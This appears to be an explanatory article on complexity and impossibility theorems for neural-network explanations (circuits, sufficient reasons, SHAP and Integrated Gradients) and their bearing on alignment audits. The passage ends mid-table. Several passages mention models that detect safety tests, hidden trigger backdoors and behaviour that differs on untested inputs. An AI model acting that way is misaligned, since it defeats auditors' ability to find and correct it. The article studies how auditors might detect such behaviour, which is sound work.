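# Impossibility and hardness results for explaining neural networks, and what they mean for audits

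## What audits ask of explanations, and how to read an impossibility proof

Impossibility and hardness results for explaining neural networks are theorems about the limits of explanation. Some prove that finding a certain kind of explanation takes too much computation. Others prove that a popular kind of explanation does not contain the answer people look for in it, or that several incompatible explanations of one network pass the same tests. These results matter for AI safety because developers and outside reviewers now examine AI models for unintended objectives, and part of that work relies on explanations. How much of that work a given theorem affects depends on the details of its proof.

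Here, an explanation is any simplified account of why a network gives its outputs, whether in terms of its inputs, its internal parts or an algorithm.

### Networks and their explanations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. The simplest common design is the multi-layer perceptron, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer therefore turns the numbers h into max(0, hW + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. The neurons' outputs for a particular input are called activations. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs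 score well on examples. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input. Language models use a larger design, the transformer, which contains multi-layer perceptrons, so theorems about perceptrons carry over to it in some cases.

Anyone with a network's weights can reproduce every step of its computation, but a full record of those steps is too long to be useful. Researchers have tried several forms of shorter explanation.

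A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much the feature contributed to one output. If a network approves a loan, for example, the applicant's income might get the largest positive score and their debts a negative one.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with their connections, that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. The usual test is to run the subset alone and compare its output with the full network's. The circuit is locally faithful if the outputs agree on some given inputs, and globally faithful if they agree on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues discuss "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but differs from it on some other inputs.

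The most ambitious form of explanation is an algorithm matched to the network's internal states. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and holds the subtotal in a certain group of neurons. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeats the first run with that group's activations copied in from the second. If the guess is right, the output should change from 6 to 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A mapping between the network and the algorithm is a causal abstraction if interventions on the two always have matching effects.

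### What an auditor may see and may conclude

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives or behaviours that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way and compares auditing tools ranging from clever prompting to reading activations.

Auditors have different levels of access to the models they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party review of AI companies, calls access black-box when the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box when the auditor also has the weights, activations and architecture. Gray-box access lies between them and might include the model's written reasoning. A separate category, "outside-the-box", includes training data, source code and internal documents. According to the proposal, outside evaluators in January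 2026 mostly had black-box access and rarely if ever saw a model's internals.

Access has since widened, but unevenly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Five days later, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report because the engagement predated the new terms. An auditor in late 2026 may therefore have anything from a document to access close to an insider's.

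More access does not necessarily lead to better findings. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an automated auditor on models with planted behaviours, and it did best with black-box tools. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Which finding matters more depends on how rarely the behaviour appears.

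What the auditor finally writes down matters at least as much as access, and three sorts of conclusion are easy to run together.

An auditor who reports finding a mechanism is claiming that it exists. For example, the auditor might report that forty neurons respond when a prompt looks like a safety test, and that switching them off changes the model's behavior. One well-checked case is enough to support this claim, even if a smaller circuit exists or the search would have failed on another network.

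A network may never use the information that one of its components carries. Typically, a researcher shows that the information is present by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read it off a layer's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how work of this kind filled a rich catalogue between 2016 and 2019, and warn researchers to be careful about what they infer from the mere presence of information. One way to test whether the network uses the information is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher changes the information and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

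"Nothing harmful is hidden" is a claim about every mechanism and every input, so no list of findings can establish it. People want this conclusion from an audit more than any other, and developers who come close to it state it as a probability. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic claims that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, training processes it deliberately designed to be adversarial, the way the models in question were trained, and an alignment assessment. Interpretability plays a modest part in such arguments. In a February report on sabotage risk, Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability work alongside tests of sabotage ability, evaluation awareness and the faithfulness of the model's written reasoning.

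Since nobody is offering a proof, a theorem that rules out certainty undermines audits less than it might seem to. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares AI audits with financial audits, which promise only "reasonable assurance" although much of the public takes them for a guarantee against fraud. It also notes that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A theorem matters more to an audit when it shows that a piece of evidence is weaker than the auditor thought.

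### Three ways for an explanation to fail

A computational hardness result concerns explanations that exist but can take too much computation to find. For example, a network contains a smallest circuit for a given behaviour, but searching every subset of a thousand neurons for it would take impractically long, and the proof shows that no other method is fast on every network. More computing power helps a little, but accepting a less demanding kind of explanation may help a lot.

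More computing power does not help when an explanation lacks the information needed to answer a question. To prove that the information is missing, one exhibits two networks that receive the same explanation but differ on that question. For example, an attribution might score income by comparing the output at the applicant's actual income with the output at an income of zero. Two networks can have the same outputs at both incomes, and so the same score, even though one network's output rises steadily between them while the other's peaks earlier and is falling at the applicant's income. A small raise would then help the applicant under the first network and hurt under the second. An auditor cannot tell from the score which case applies, and would need a different explanation or a direct test.

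Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations meet the accepted criteria. For example, a network may have two separate pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour. Each passes the sufficiency test, so a researcher who stops after finding one will report it as the only mechanism and miss the other. Here the remedy is a stricter criterion, if anyone can justify one.

Reducing one of these difficulties can make another worse. Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy inside a network may make circuits easier to find, because there are more of them, but also give the researcher more competing explanations to choose from.

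### Measuring the cost of a search

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example. The input is a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, which at 300 variables is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

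Small changes to the question move it between complexity classes, and questions about circuits change class in the same way.

| Class | Question about a formula | Similar question about a network |
|---|---|---|
| P | Does this assignment make it true? | Does this circuit give the network's output on this input? |
| NP | Does any assignment make it true? | Does any circuit of at most u neurons do so? |
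| coNP | Do all assignments make it true? | Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Can some of the variables be set so that it is true whatever the others are? | Does any circuit of at most u neurons match the network on every input? |
| #P | How many assignments make it true? | How many such circuits are there? |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Theorists call these problems tractable. For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, such as a satisfying assignment. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has evidence of this kind, such as one failing assignment. At the second level of the hierarchy, even checking a proposed answer is hard, because the check is itself a question about all cases. #P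 contains counting problems, which can be hard even when finding one example is easy.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Theorists prove that a problem is hard by showing how to rewrite every instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new one. For example, Adolfi and colleagues turn a graph into a network with one neuron per vertex and one per edge, so that a fast algorithm for finding circuits would also solve a hard graph problem quickly. The conclusion that no such algorithm exists depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ.

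A hard problem may still be feasible to solve if it is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the fast-growing part of the running time depends only on some quantity k that may stay small in practice. If a network has a billion components and k is 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a trillion, which is feasible, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs an infeasible 10⁹⁰. Problems that are hard for the class W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable for the chosen k, assuming a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP.

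The other option is to accept an approximate answer. If the smallest circuit has 100 neurons, an additive guarantee might limit the answer to five extra neurons, or 105 in total, and a multiplicative one might limit it to 10 per cent extra, or 110. Some algorithms instead guarantee a correct answer with high probability. An inapproximability theorem rules out a specific guarantee, so it is worth checking which one. A proof that no efficient method gets arbitrarily close to the optimum does not by itself rule out an efficient method that always stays within a factor of two.

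### Worst cases and typical cases

SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it. Checking a chip design or a piece of software can produce formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and modern solvers can handle many of them by exploiting their structure. Once the solver fixes a few variables, many others follow, and each dead end yields a rule that cuts off similar ones. But standard solvers still fail on some short formulas, such as those asserting that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole among n holes. These formulas are obviously false, but they defeat the solvers at quite small n. A worst-case hardness result shows that such hard instances exist, but not how often they come up in practice.

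For explanations, the question is whether trained networks resemble chip designs or pigeonhole problems. Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks may have structure that makes the search easy, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods for finding circuits often give conflicting and unfaithful results. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a method can do badly either when the problem is hard or when the method is poor, and SAT solvers were once poor too. What typical networks are like also doesn't matter when somebody builds a network to defeat the auditor.

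Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as the right place to start when little is known about a problem, because it needs no assumptions about which networks training produces. They think researchers can learn from a hardness proof which demand to relax, and they don't want such results to bring research to a halt.

Sceptics compare these theorems with the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which state that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Those theorems are correct, but they have hardly troubled people who train models, because the problems people care about are nothing like an average over all possible problems. Similarly, an auditor does not need to predict every output of a model. It may be enough to find the computation that registers whether the model is being tested, alter it, and see whether the model's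 behaviour gets worse. An impossibility theorem matters little to an audit unless it rules out a concrete plan of this kind.

This demand is fair but biased, because people can only spell out plans for the kinds of misalignment they can already picture, and those are probably easier to detect. The comparison fits a hardness proof about networks that a theorist constructed from a graph, but it fits badly when the failure holds for every network or the counterexample is a small change to an ordinary one.

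### Four questions for any theorem

The theorems therefore have to be taken one at a time, with the same questions for each.

1. For which networks does the proof establish failure?
2. What does it require of the explanation: that it be the smallest, the only one, exact, valid on all inputs?
3. What access does it assume?
4. Would an audit's conclusion change?

An impossibility result may hold for all networks, for almost all networks in some precise sense, or for at least one network constructed for the proof. Only in the last case can an auditor still hope that the result doesn't apply to the model being audited.

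Many negative results are narrower than they look because they require properties of the explanation that an audit may not need. An audit does not need the smallest possible circuit for its own sake; a faithful circuit with some superfluous neurons is enough. Validity on all inputs does matter, because audits are meant to catch models that behave well on every tested input and badly on an untested one.

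A theorem about an auditor who can only query a model may no longer apply once the auditor has the weights. But hardness proofs for circuits already assume full access to the weights and activations, so a developer can't get around them by sharing more of the model's internals.

Whether an impossibility or hardness theorem undermines an audit depends on which of the three conclusions the auditors draw. If finding the smallest circuit takes too much computation, they can still say "we found this mechanism" as long as somebody has checked the mechanism they found. If several incompatible circuits fit the model's behavior, they have less reason to single out the one they found, or to expect that removing it will fix the model. Nearly every such theorem casts doubt on "nothing harmful is hidden" when auditors assert it as a certainty. If they state it as a probability, the theorems weaken it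 only to the extent that the probability depends on the explanation in question.

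## Finding the smallest explanation of a decision or a behaviour

A circuit that takes up half the network explains very little, so researchers look for small explanations, and theorists usually look for the smallest. They have studied the problems of finding the fewest input values that fix a decision and the fewest neurons that produce a behaviour.

### The inputs that settle a decision

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal whose automatic system rejects a paper for having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason if no change to the rest of the paper could have reversed the decision.

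One network small enough to work through by hand takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. It needs only one hidden neuron, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), and outputs 1 if h is at least 1. On the input (1, 1, 0), h is 1, so the network outputs 1.

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are fixed and x₃ varies, h is 1 or 2 and the output is 1 either way, so the pair is a sufficient reason. No single value is enough. With only x₁ = 1 fixed, the input could be (1, 0, 0), which gives 0. With only x₂ = 1 fixed, it could be (0, 1, 0), and with only x₃ = 0 fixed, it could be (0, 0, 0), both of which also give 0. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two values. On the input (1, 1, 1), any two of the three values are sufficient, so there are three smallest sufficient reasons and no basis for preferring one.

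This took only a few checks because three inputs have eight subsets. With 300 inputs there are 2³⁰⁰ subsets, and checking one of them may mean running the network on a huge number of settings of the remaining inputs. Barceló and colleagues prove that no method avoids these difficulties in general for multi-layer perceptrons, given the usual conjectures of complexity theory. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Deciding whether there is one with at most k values is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means it is as hard as any problem in that level.

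### How the difficulty varies with the model

People commonly say that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues used complexity theory to test this claim, comparing how hard it is to compute answers to the same questions about each type of model.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
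| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each input affects the total independently of the others, so one can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, fix the top k and set the rest to the values that count most against it. If the decision stays the same, those k values are a sufficient reason for it; otherwise, no set of k values is. Additive models, which add up a separate function of each input, are just as easy to explain when the inputs are binary, because a function of a single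 binary input is equivalent to a weight and a constant.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret. A tree tests one input at a time until it reaches a decision. The values it tested always form a sufficient reason, but not necessarily the smallest one. For example, a tree that computes the majority of three bits might test x₃ first. On the input (1, 1, 0), it then has to test all three bits, although the values of x₁ and x₂ are enough to determine the output.

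Even checking an explanation is hard when many trees decide by majority vote. Suppose a formula consists of m short clauses that must all be true. We can build one small tree per clause that votes 1 when its clause is true, and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority votes 1 only if every clause is true, so the ensemble computes the formula. If the ensemble outputs 0 on some input, checking whether it would output 0 on every input is the same as checking whether the formula is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete.

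For neural networks, depth makes a limited difference. The hardness results in the table already hold for a small fixed number of layers. Using a finer scale of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues show that, if a standard type of conjecture holds, finding the smallest change that flips a decision is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, at least when the weights have limited precision. But Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard with just one hidden layer.

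Barceló and colleagues point out that their measure describes worst cases and that the ranking of models depends on the question, and they don't present it as the right definition of interpretability. For example, linear classifiers rank above trees for sufficient reasons but below them for counting.

In an audit, sufficient reasons would be most useful for studying a backdoor. Suppose a model writes faulty code whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. That phrase is a sufficient reason for the faulty code, and probably a short one. An auditor who already has one such prompt can delete words one at a time, rerunning the model after each deletion, until only the phrase is left. The result is still useful if it includes a couple of unnecessary words, and the auditor doesn't need a proof that the phrase works in every possible prompt. Finding the first such prompt is harder, and these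 theorems do not cover that problem.

### What it means for neurons to be responsible

Adolfi and colleagues ask similar questions about the inside of the network. They separately define several senses in which some neurons can be responsible for a behaviour. Here, M(x) is the network's output on input x, and C(x) is the output of a circuit C that runs alone.

- A sufficient circuit reproduces the output without the rest of the network: C(x) = M(x).
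- A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves none of them intact.
- An ablation circuit is a set of neurons whose removal from the full network changes the output.
- A patching circuit can carry an output from one input to another. If a researcher copies its activations from a run on y into a run on x, the network outputs M(y), and this works for every x in a chosen set.

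Necessary circuits and ablation circuits are easy to confuse. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which three hidden neurons a, b and c each equal a positive input x, and the network outputs a − b + c, which equals x. Removing c changes the output to 0, so c by itself is an ablation circuit. It is not a necessary circuit, because a alone also gives x. So even if switching off a component makes a behaviour vanish, a circuit without that component may still produce the behaviour.

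Some of these definitions are trivial to meet without a size limit. For example, the whole network is a sufficient circuit for anything it does. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a circuit of the required kind with at most u neurons. For given inputs, this problem is NP-complete for sufficient, ablation and patching circuits, and at least NP-hard for necessary circuits.

### Turning a graph into a network

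The proof for sufficient circuits starts from cliques, which are sets of points in a graph where every two points share an edge, such as the three corners of a triangle. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k points is NP-hard, and Adolfi and colleagues turn every instance of this problem into a search for a sufficient circuit.

Take a graph with points A, B, C and D and edges AB, BC, AC and CD, and look for a clique of three.

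1. Create one input neuron and give it the value 1.
2. Add a neuron for each point. It copies the input, so its value is 1.
3. Add a neuron for each edge. It adds the values of its two endpoints and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if both endpoints are present and 0 if either is missing.
4. Add an output neuron that outputs 1 if at least three edge neurons are active, because a triangle has three edges. For a clique of k points the threshold is k(k − 1)/2.
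5. Ask whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons: the input, the output, three points and three edges.

The full network has ten neurons and outputs 1. Any circuit that also outputs 1 needs three edge neurons and the neurons for all their endpoints. The edges AB, BC and CD touch four points, so their circuit has nine neurons, which is over the limit of eight. The edges AB, BC and AC touch only three points, so their circuit has eight. Three edges touch only three points when they form a triangle, which is the clique we are looking for, so a small enough circuit exists exactly when the graph contains that clique. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques fast.

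The same construction shows why restricting the network doesn't help much. However large the graph, the network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Since the clique problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by k, the circuit problem stays hard even when all of these quantities are small at once. Limiting both depth and width makes it tractable, but only because that keeps the total number of neurons small enough to try every subset.

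If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem moves up to the second level of the hierarchy. Adolfi and colleagues prove this by starting from a different problem, about a formula that consists of many terms joined by "or" and is true under every assignment. That problem is to decide how few of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true. They build a network with a pair of neurons for each term, so that dropping terms from the formula corresponds to dropping neurons from the circuit.

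An NP-complete problem can be translated efficiently into a SAT formula, so searches for a circuit that matches the network on given inputs could use SAT solvers, which often work well. Researchers don't expect an efficient translation for the version that covers all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also think that the gap between the two versions partly explains interpretability illusions. That may be so, but the illusions can be explained without complexity theory, because a circuit selected to match the network on certain inputs may not match it on others, even if both searches were easy.

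### Approximate answers

Adolfi and colleagues rule out five weaker alternatives to a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit. The results cover sufficient, necessary, ablation and patching circuits. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of its size. The results also rule out a fast method that is wrong in only a few cases, one that is right with high probability, and one that is always right and usually fast.

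For sufficient circuits, the proof about percentages does not rule out an efficient method that always finds one within a factor of two of the smallest size. For necessary circuits, however, no efficient method can guarantee staying within any fixed factor of the smallest size.

The result about methods that are wrong in only a few cases gives little evidence about whether trained networks are among the failures. It therefore does little to settle whether real networks are easier to explain than worst cases. "A few" refers to the number of failures, and there are exponentially many networks of any given size, so a method that failed on one network in a million would still fail on far more than a few.

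### What can be found quickly

One kind of circuit is easy to find. If we remove a network's neurons one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and wrong by the end. So for some j, removing the first j neurons leaves the output intact and removing the next one changes it.

Binary search quickly finds a point in the list of neurons where removing one more makes the circuit fail. With a thousand neurons, the search starts by removing the first 500. If the output is still right, it tries a point further down the list, and otherwise one further up. About ten tests are enough. The remaining neurons form what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit that fails if one known neuron is removed. A similar search works for patching.

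The guarantee is weak, since a circuit of a thousand neurons would meet it even if 999 of them did nothing. Removing the breaking point is also only certain to break the circuit when the circuit runs alone. In the full network, neurons outside the circuit may compensate. Still, the method can produce fairly small circuits if the list starts with the neurons that seem to matter least, judged, for example, by their gradients, which measure how much a small change in each neuron affects the output.

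Two other searches are more directly useful to auditors. One is for neurons that are active above some threshold on every input in one set and below it on every input in another. This takes polynomial time, since the auditor only has to run the network on all the inputs and read off the activations. An auditor can therefore quickly find any neurons that respond to prompts resembling safety tests but not to ordinary ones, and test the effect of switching each one off.

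Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a group of twenty neurons is redundant, meaning that a given output stays the same whichever of them are removed. Questions like this are coNP-complete in general, but the computation needed depends mainly on the size of the group. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, so the auditor can try them all. Two hundred neurons have far too many to try.

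### Deleting one neuron at a time

Automated circuit discovery often works by deletion. The algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023 tests the network's components one at a time and removes each one if the behaviour changes little enough. The number of tests grows linearly with the number of components. An algorithm this fast can't solve an NP-hard problem in general unless P equals NP, and small examples show how this one fails.

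Sometimes components cancel out. Suppose neurons a, b and c each compute x, and the network outputs a − b + c, which equals x. Removing a or c leaves 0, and removing b leaves 2x. Since removing any one neuron changes the output, the algorithm keeps all three, although removing a and b together would leave c, which is enough by itself.

The order of deletion can also matter when nothing cancels. Take a network with one input x and two redundant neurons, a and b:

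- r, s and t each copy x;
- a = max(0, r);
- b = max(0, s + t − 1);
- the output is 1 if a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

On the input 1, both a and b are active, and either is enough to keep the output at 1. If the algorithm tries removing a first, it removes a and then r, which no longer feeds into anything, but has to keep the other three hidden neurons, b, s and t. If it tries removing b first, it removes b, s and t and keeps only two hidden neurons, a and r.

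The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose b needs a hundred active neurons instead of two. The algorithm then ends with either 101 hidden neurons or 2. No further deletion is possible in either case, so you can't tell from the larger circuit that one about a fiftieth of the size was available. Hadad and colleagues, following Conmy and colleagues, work back from the last layer and go through the neurons within each layer in numerical order, but this numbering is arbitrary in an ordinary network.

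Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which they illustrate with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1. Part v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ are 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and v₆ is always 0. The identical pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. The examples in the table are adapted from theirs.

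| Grade | What it requires | Example | Tests needed for n parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known part breaks the circuit | All six parts (v₁ is a breaking point, v₆ is useless) | About log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | n, if adding parts never breaks a working circuit |
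| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | No efficient method in general |

A single pass of deletion always produces a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but it may keep a part that later deletions make unnecessary. Repeating the pass until no more parts can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit.

The condition in the third row, monotonicity, means that a working circuit keeps working when parts are added. Hadad and colleagues prove that under this condition one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, which stops working if any of its parts are removed. This circuit may still not be the smallest one. The network built from the graph is monotonic on its input because its connections only add to the output. If the algorithm deletes the neuron for edge AC first, it ends with edges AB, BC and CD, which take nine neurons instead of eight.

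Nobody has settled how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size when parts can cancel each other out, and Adolfi and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is more relevant to audits than the problems they settled, because an auditor would often accept a circuit with no superfluous parts, even if a smaller one exists elsewhere.

### Whether an audit needs the smallest circuit

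The hardness proofs depend on two requirements that audits rarely have. The first is a limit on the explanation's size. An audit can tolerate some superfluous neurons, but not too many. If an auditor has to remove half the network to stop a model from deceiving its users, they have learned almost nothing about the deception and have probably ruined the model.

The circuit must also give exactly the same output as the network, which in most of the proofs is 0 or 1. People who look for circuits in language models usually accept an output that is close enough on average over a set of prompts. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that allowing approximate outputs might make the problem easier, but they don't explore this. A small tolerance wouldn't help in the networks they construct, because any error there is an error of 1. The theorems don't establish whether it would help in a model that outputs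 probabilities, with errors averaged over a thousand prompts.

Some audit conclusions are at greater risk of error. An auditor who says that a behaviour can't occur without a certain set of neurons is claiming to have found a necessary circuit. Saying that no small group of neurons controls a behaviour amounts to claiming that a search for ablation circuits found none. This is weak evidence if the search used deletion, which is known to miss circuits.

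How much a method misses in practice depends on the structure of trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues take the poor results of existing methods as evidence that trained networks lack a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find. But they also explain those results by noting that the methods are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which undercuts the evidence. If the methods were never looking for the smallest circuit, their poor results don't show that it is hard to find in trained networks. Testing that would require a method that does look for the smallest circuit.

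### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues have done this for small networks, using solvers. Their method uses blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the behaviour. In the network with the redundant neurons a and b, a blocking set must interrupt both routes, so it needs one of a and r together with one of b, s and t, which gives six pairs. A working circuit must include at least one neuron from every pair, since otherwise removing that pair would leave the circuit intact and the behaviour would survive. The set {a, r} meets this condition and no single neuron does, so {a, r} is the smallest set of hidden neurons that works.

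Finding the smallest set that shares a neuron with every blocking set is itself NP-complete, but modern solvers often manage it. Even a partial list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In tests on a tiny network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues listed only blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the circuit that ordinary deletion had found matched this bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible.

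Their other guarantees concern faithfulness. An input-robust circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's output for every input in a small region around the given ones, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a certain amount per pixel. A patching-robust circuit's output stays within the tolerance when the removed parts are set to any values that inputs from such a region could produce.

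Hadad and colleagues check input robustness by placing a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeding both the same input, and using a verifier to determine whether their outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. A verifier is a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs and splits the region into cases when the bounds are too loose. Hadad and colleagues run this check at every step of the deletion algorithm and compare the results with those from the same algorithm when it tests only the sample images.

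| What the network does | Parts | Kept after testing samples | Of these circuits, share that are robust | Kept with certification | Time with certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) | about 30 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognises traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
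| Guides a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sizes and times are averages. The parts are neurons in the digit network and, in the other networks, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. Testing only the samples took less than a second. On all four networks, most of the circuits found this way failed somewhere in the small region around the images, but circuits with a guarantee were only one to three parts larger on average.

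The failure rate depends on how strict the test is. The 19.2 per cent figure for handwritten digits comes from a test that limits how far the score for the correct digit may drift. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sample-tested circuits passed. The verifier also searches for the worst input in the region, which might never arise by chance. An auditor who suspects concealment should care about such inputs, even if they may not matter for describing typical behaviour.

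Certification can also make a circuit too large to serve as an explanation. When Hadad and colleagues made the region around each digit five times wider, the certified circuit grew from about 16 neurons to 29, nearly the whole network. With the patching guarantee, the circuits for small photographs kept 66 of the 72 filters and took an hour and a half to find.

Requiring both kinds of robustness at once makes the test monotonic, so one pass of deletion gives a subset-minimal circuit, but only if activations from different inputs can be freely combined. In an ordinary network, usually no single image would produce half the activations from one image together with half from another, so the proof doesn't automatically apply.

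Scale is the main obstacle. Verifiers can now handle image networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say that transformers remain a major challenge. On the photograph network, certification took about 40 seconds per filter. At that rate, a model with a million parts would need more than a year, and each check would take longer on a larger model. The guarantee would also cover only small regions around inputs the auditor already had, so a circuit could pass and still differ from the model on a prompt that contains a hidden trigger.

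## Feature attributions that say nothing about local behaviour

Feature attributions are much easier to obtain than smallest circuits, and people use them to answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would have got an applicant the loan, or whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of the image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most widely used scores cannot be used to answer such questions for neural networks in general, even when computed exactly.

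### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign scores

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare an input x with a baseline, which may be a single reference input, such as an all-black image, or a collection of them, such as the training data.

SHAP starts from a baseline input X and switches its features to their values in x one at a time, in random order. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature switches, taken over all orders and all baseline inputs. With p features, and with S standing for the set of features that switch before feature j, the score is

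φⱼ = average over X of Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S and j from x, the rest from X) − f(S from x, the rest from X) ].

Integrated Gradients moves all the features together along a straight line from a baseline b to x. It multiplies the total change in feature j by the average slope of the output in that feature along the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different attributions for f = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Under SHAP, each feature gets 1/2. The output stays at 0 until both features have switched from 0 to 1, so whichever switches last gets the whole change of 1, and each feature is last in half of the orderings. Integrated Gradients instead integrates the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Both features equal α on that line, so the slopes are 2α² and α², and the attributions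 are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that the question of which answer is correct is usually ill-posed, because it depends on which axioms one prefers.

The two methods do share some axioms. In the example, both pairs of scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

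Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline. Linearity concerns functions that are sums of separate functions of each feature. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then the score of feature j must be the score it would get from fⱼ alone. Many users consider SHAP and Integrated Gradients more reliable than simpler methods because they have these properties.

### A rising function and a falling one with the same score

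When a network has only one input feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline, so the score does not depend on the slope at x.

Suppose an applicant earns 50 thousand a year, and the baseline is two earlier applicants who earn 20 and 80 thousand. Four networks output 0.5 for this applicant.

| Network | Output at 20 | Output from 45 to 55 | Output at 80 | Baseline average | Score for income |
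|---|---|---|---|---|---|
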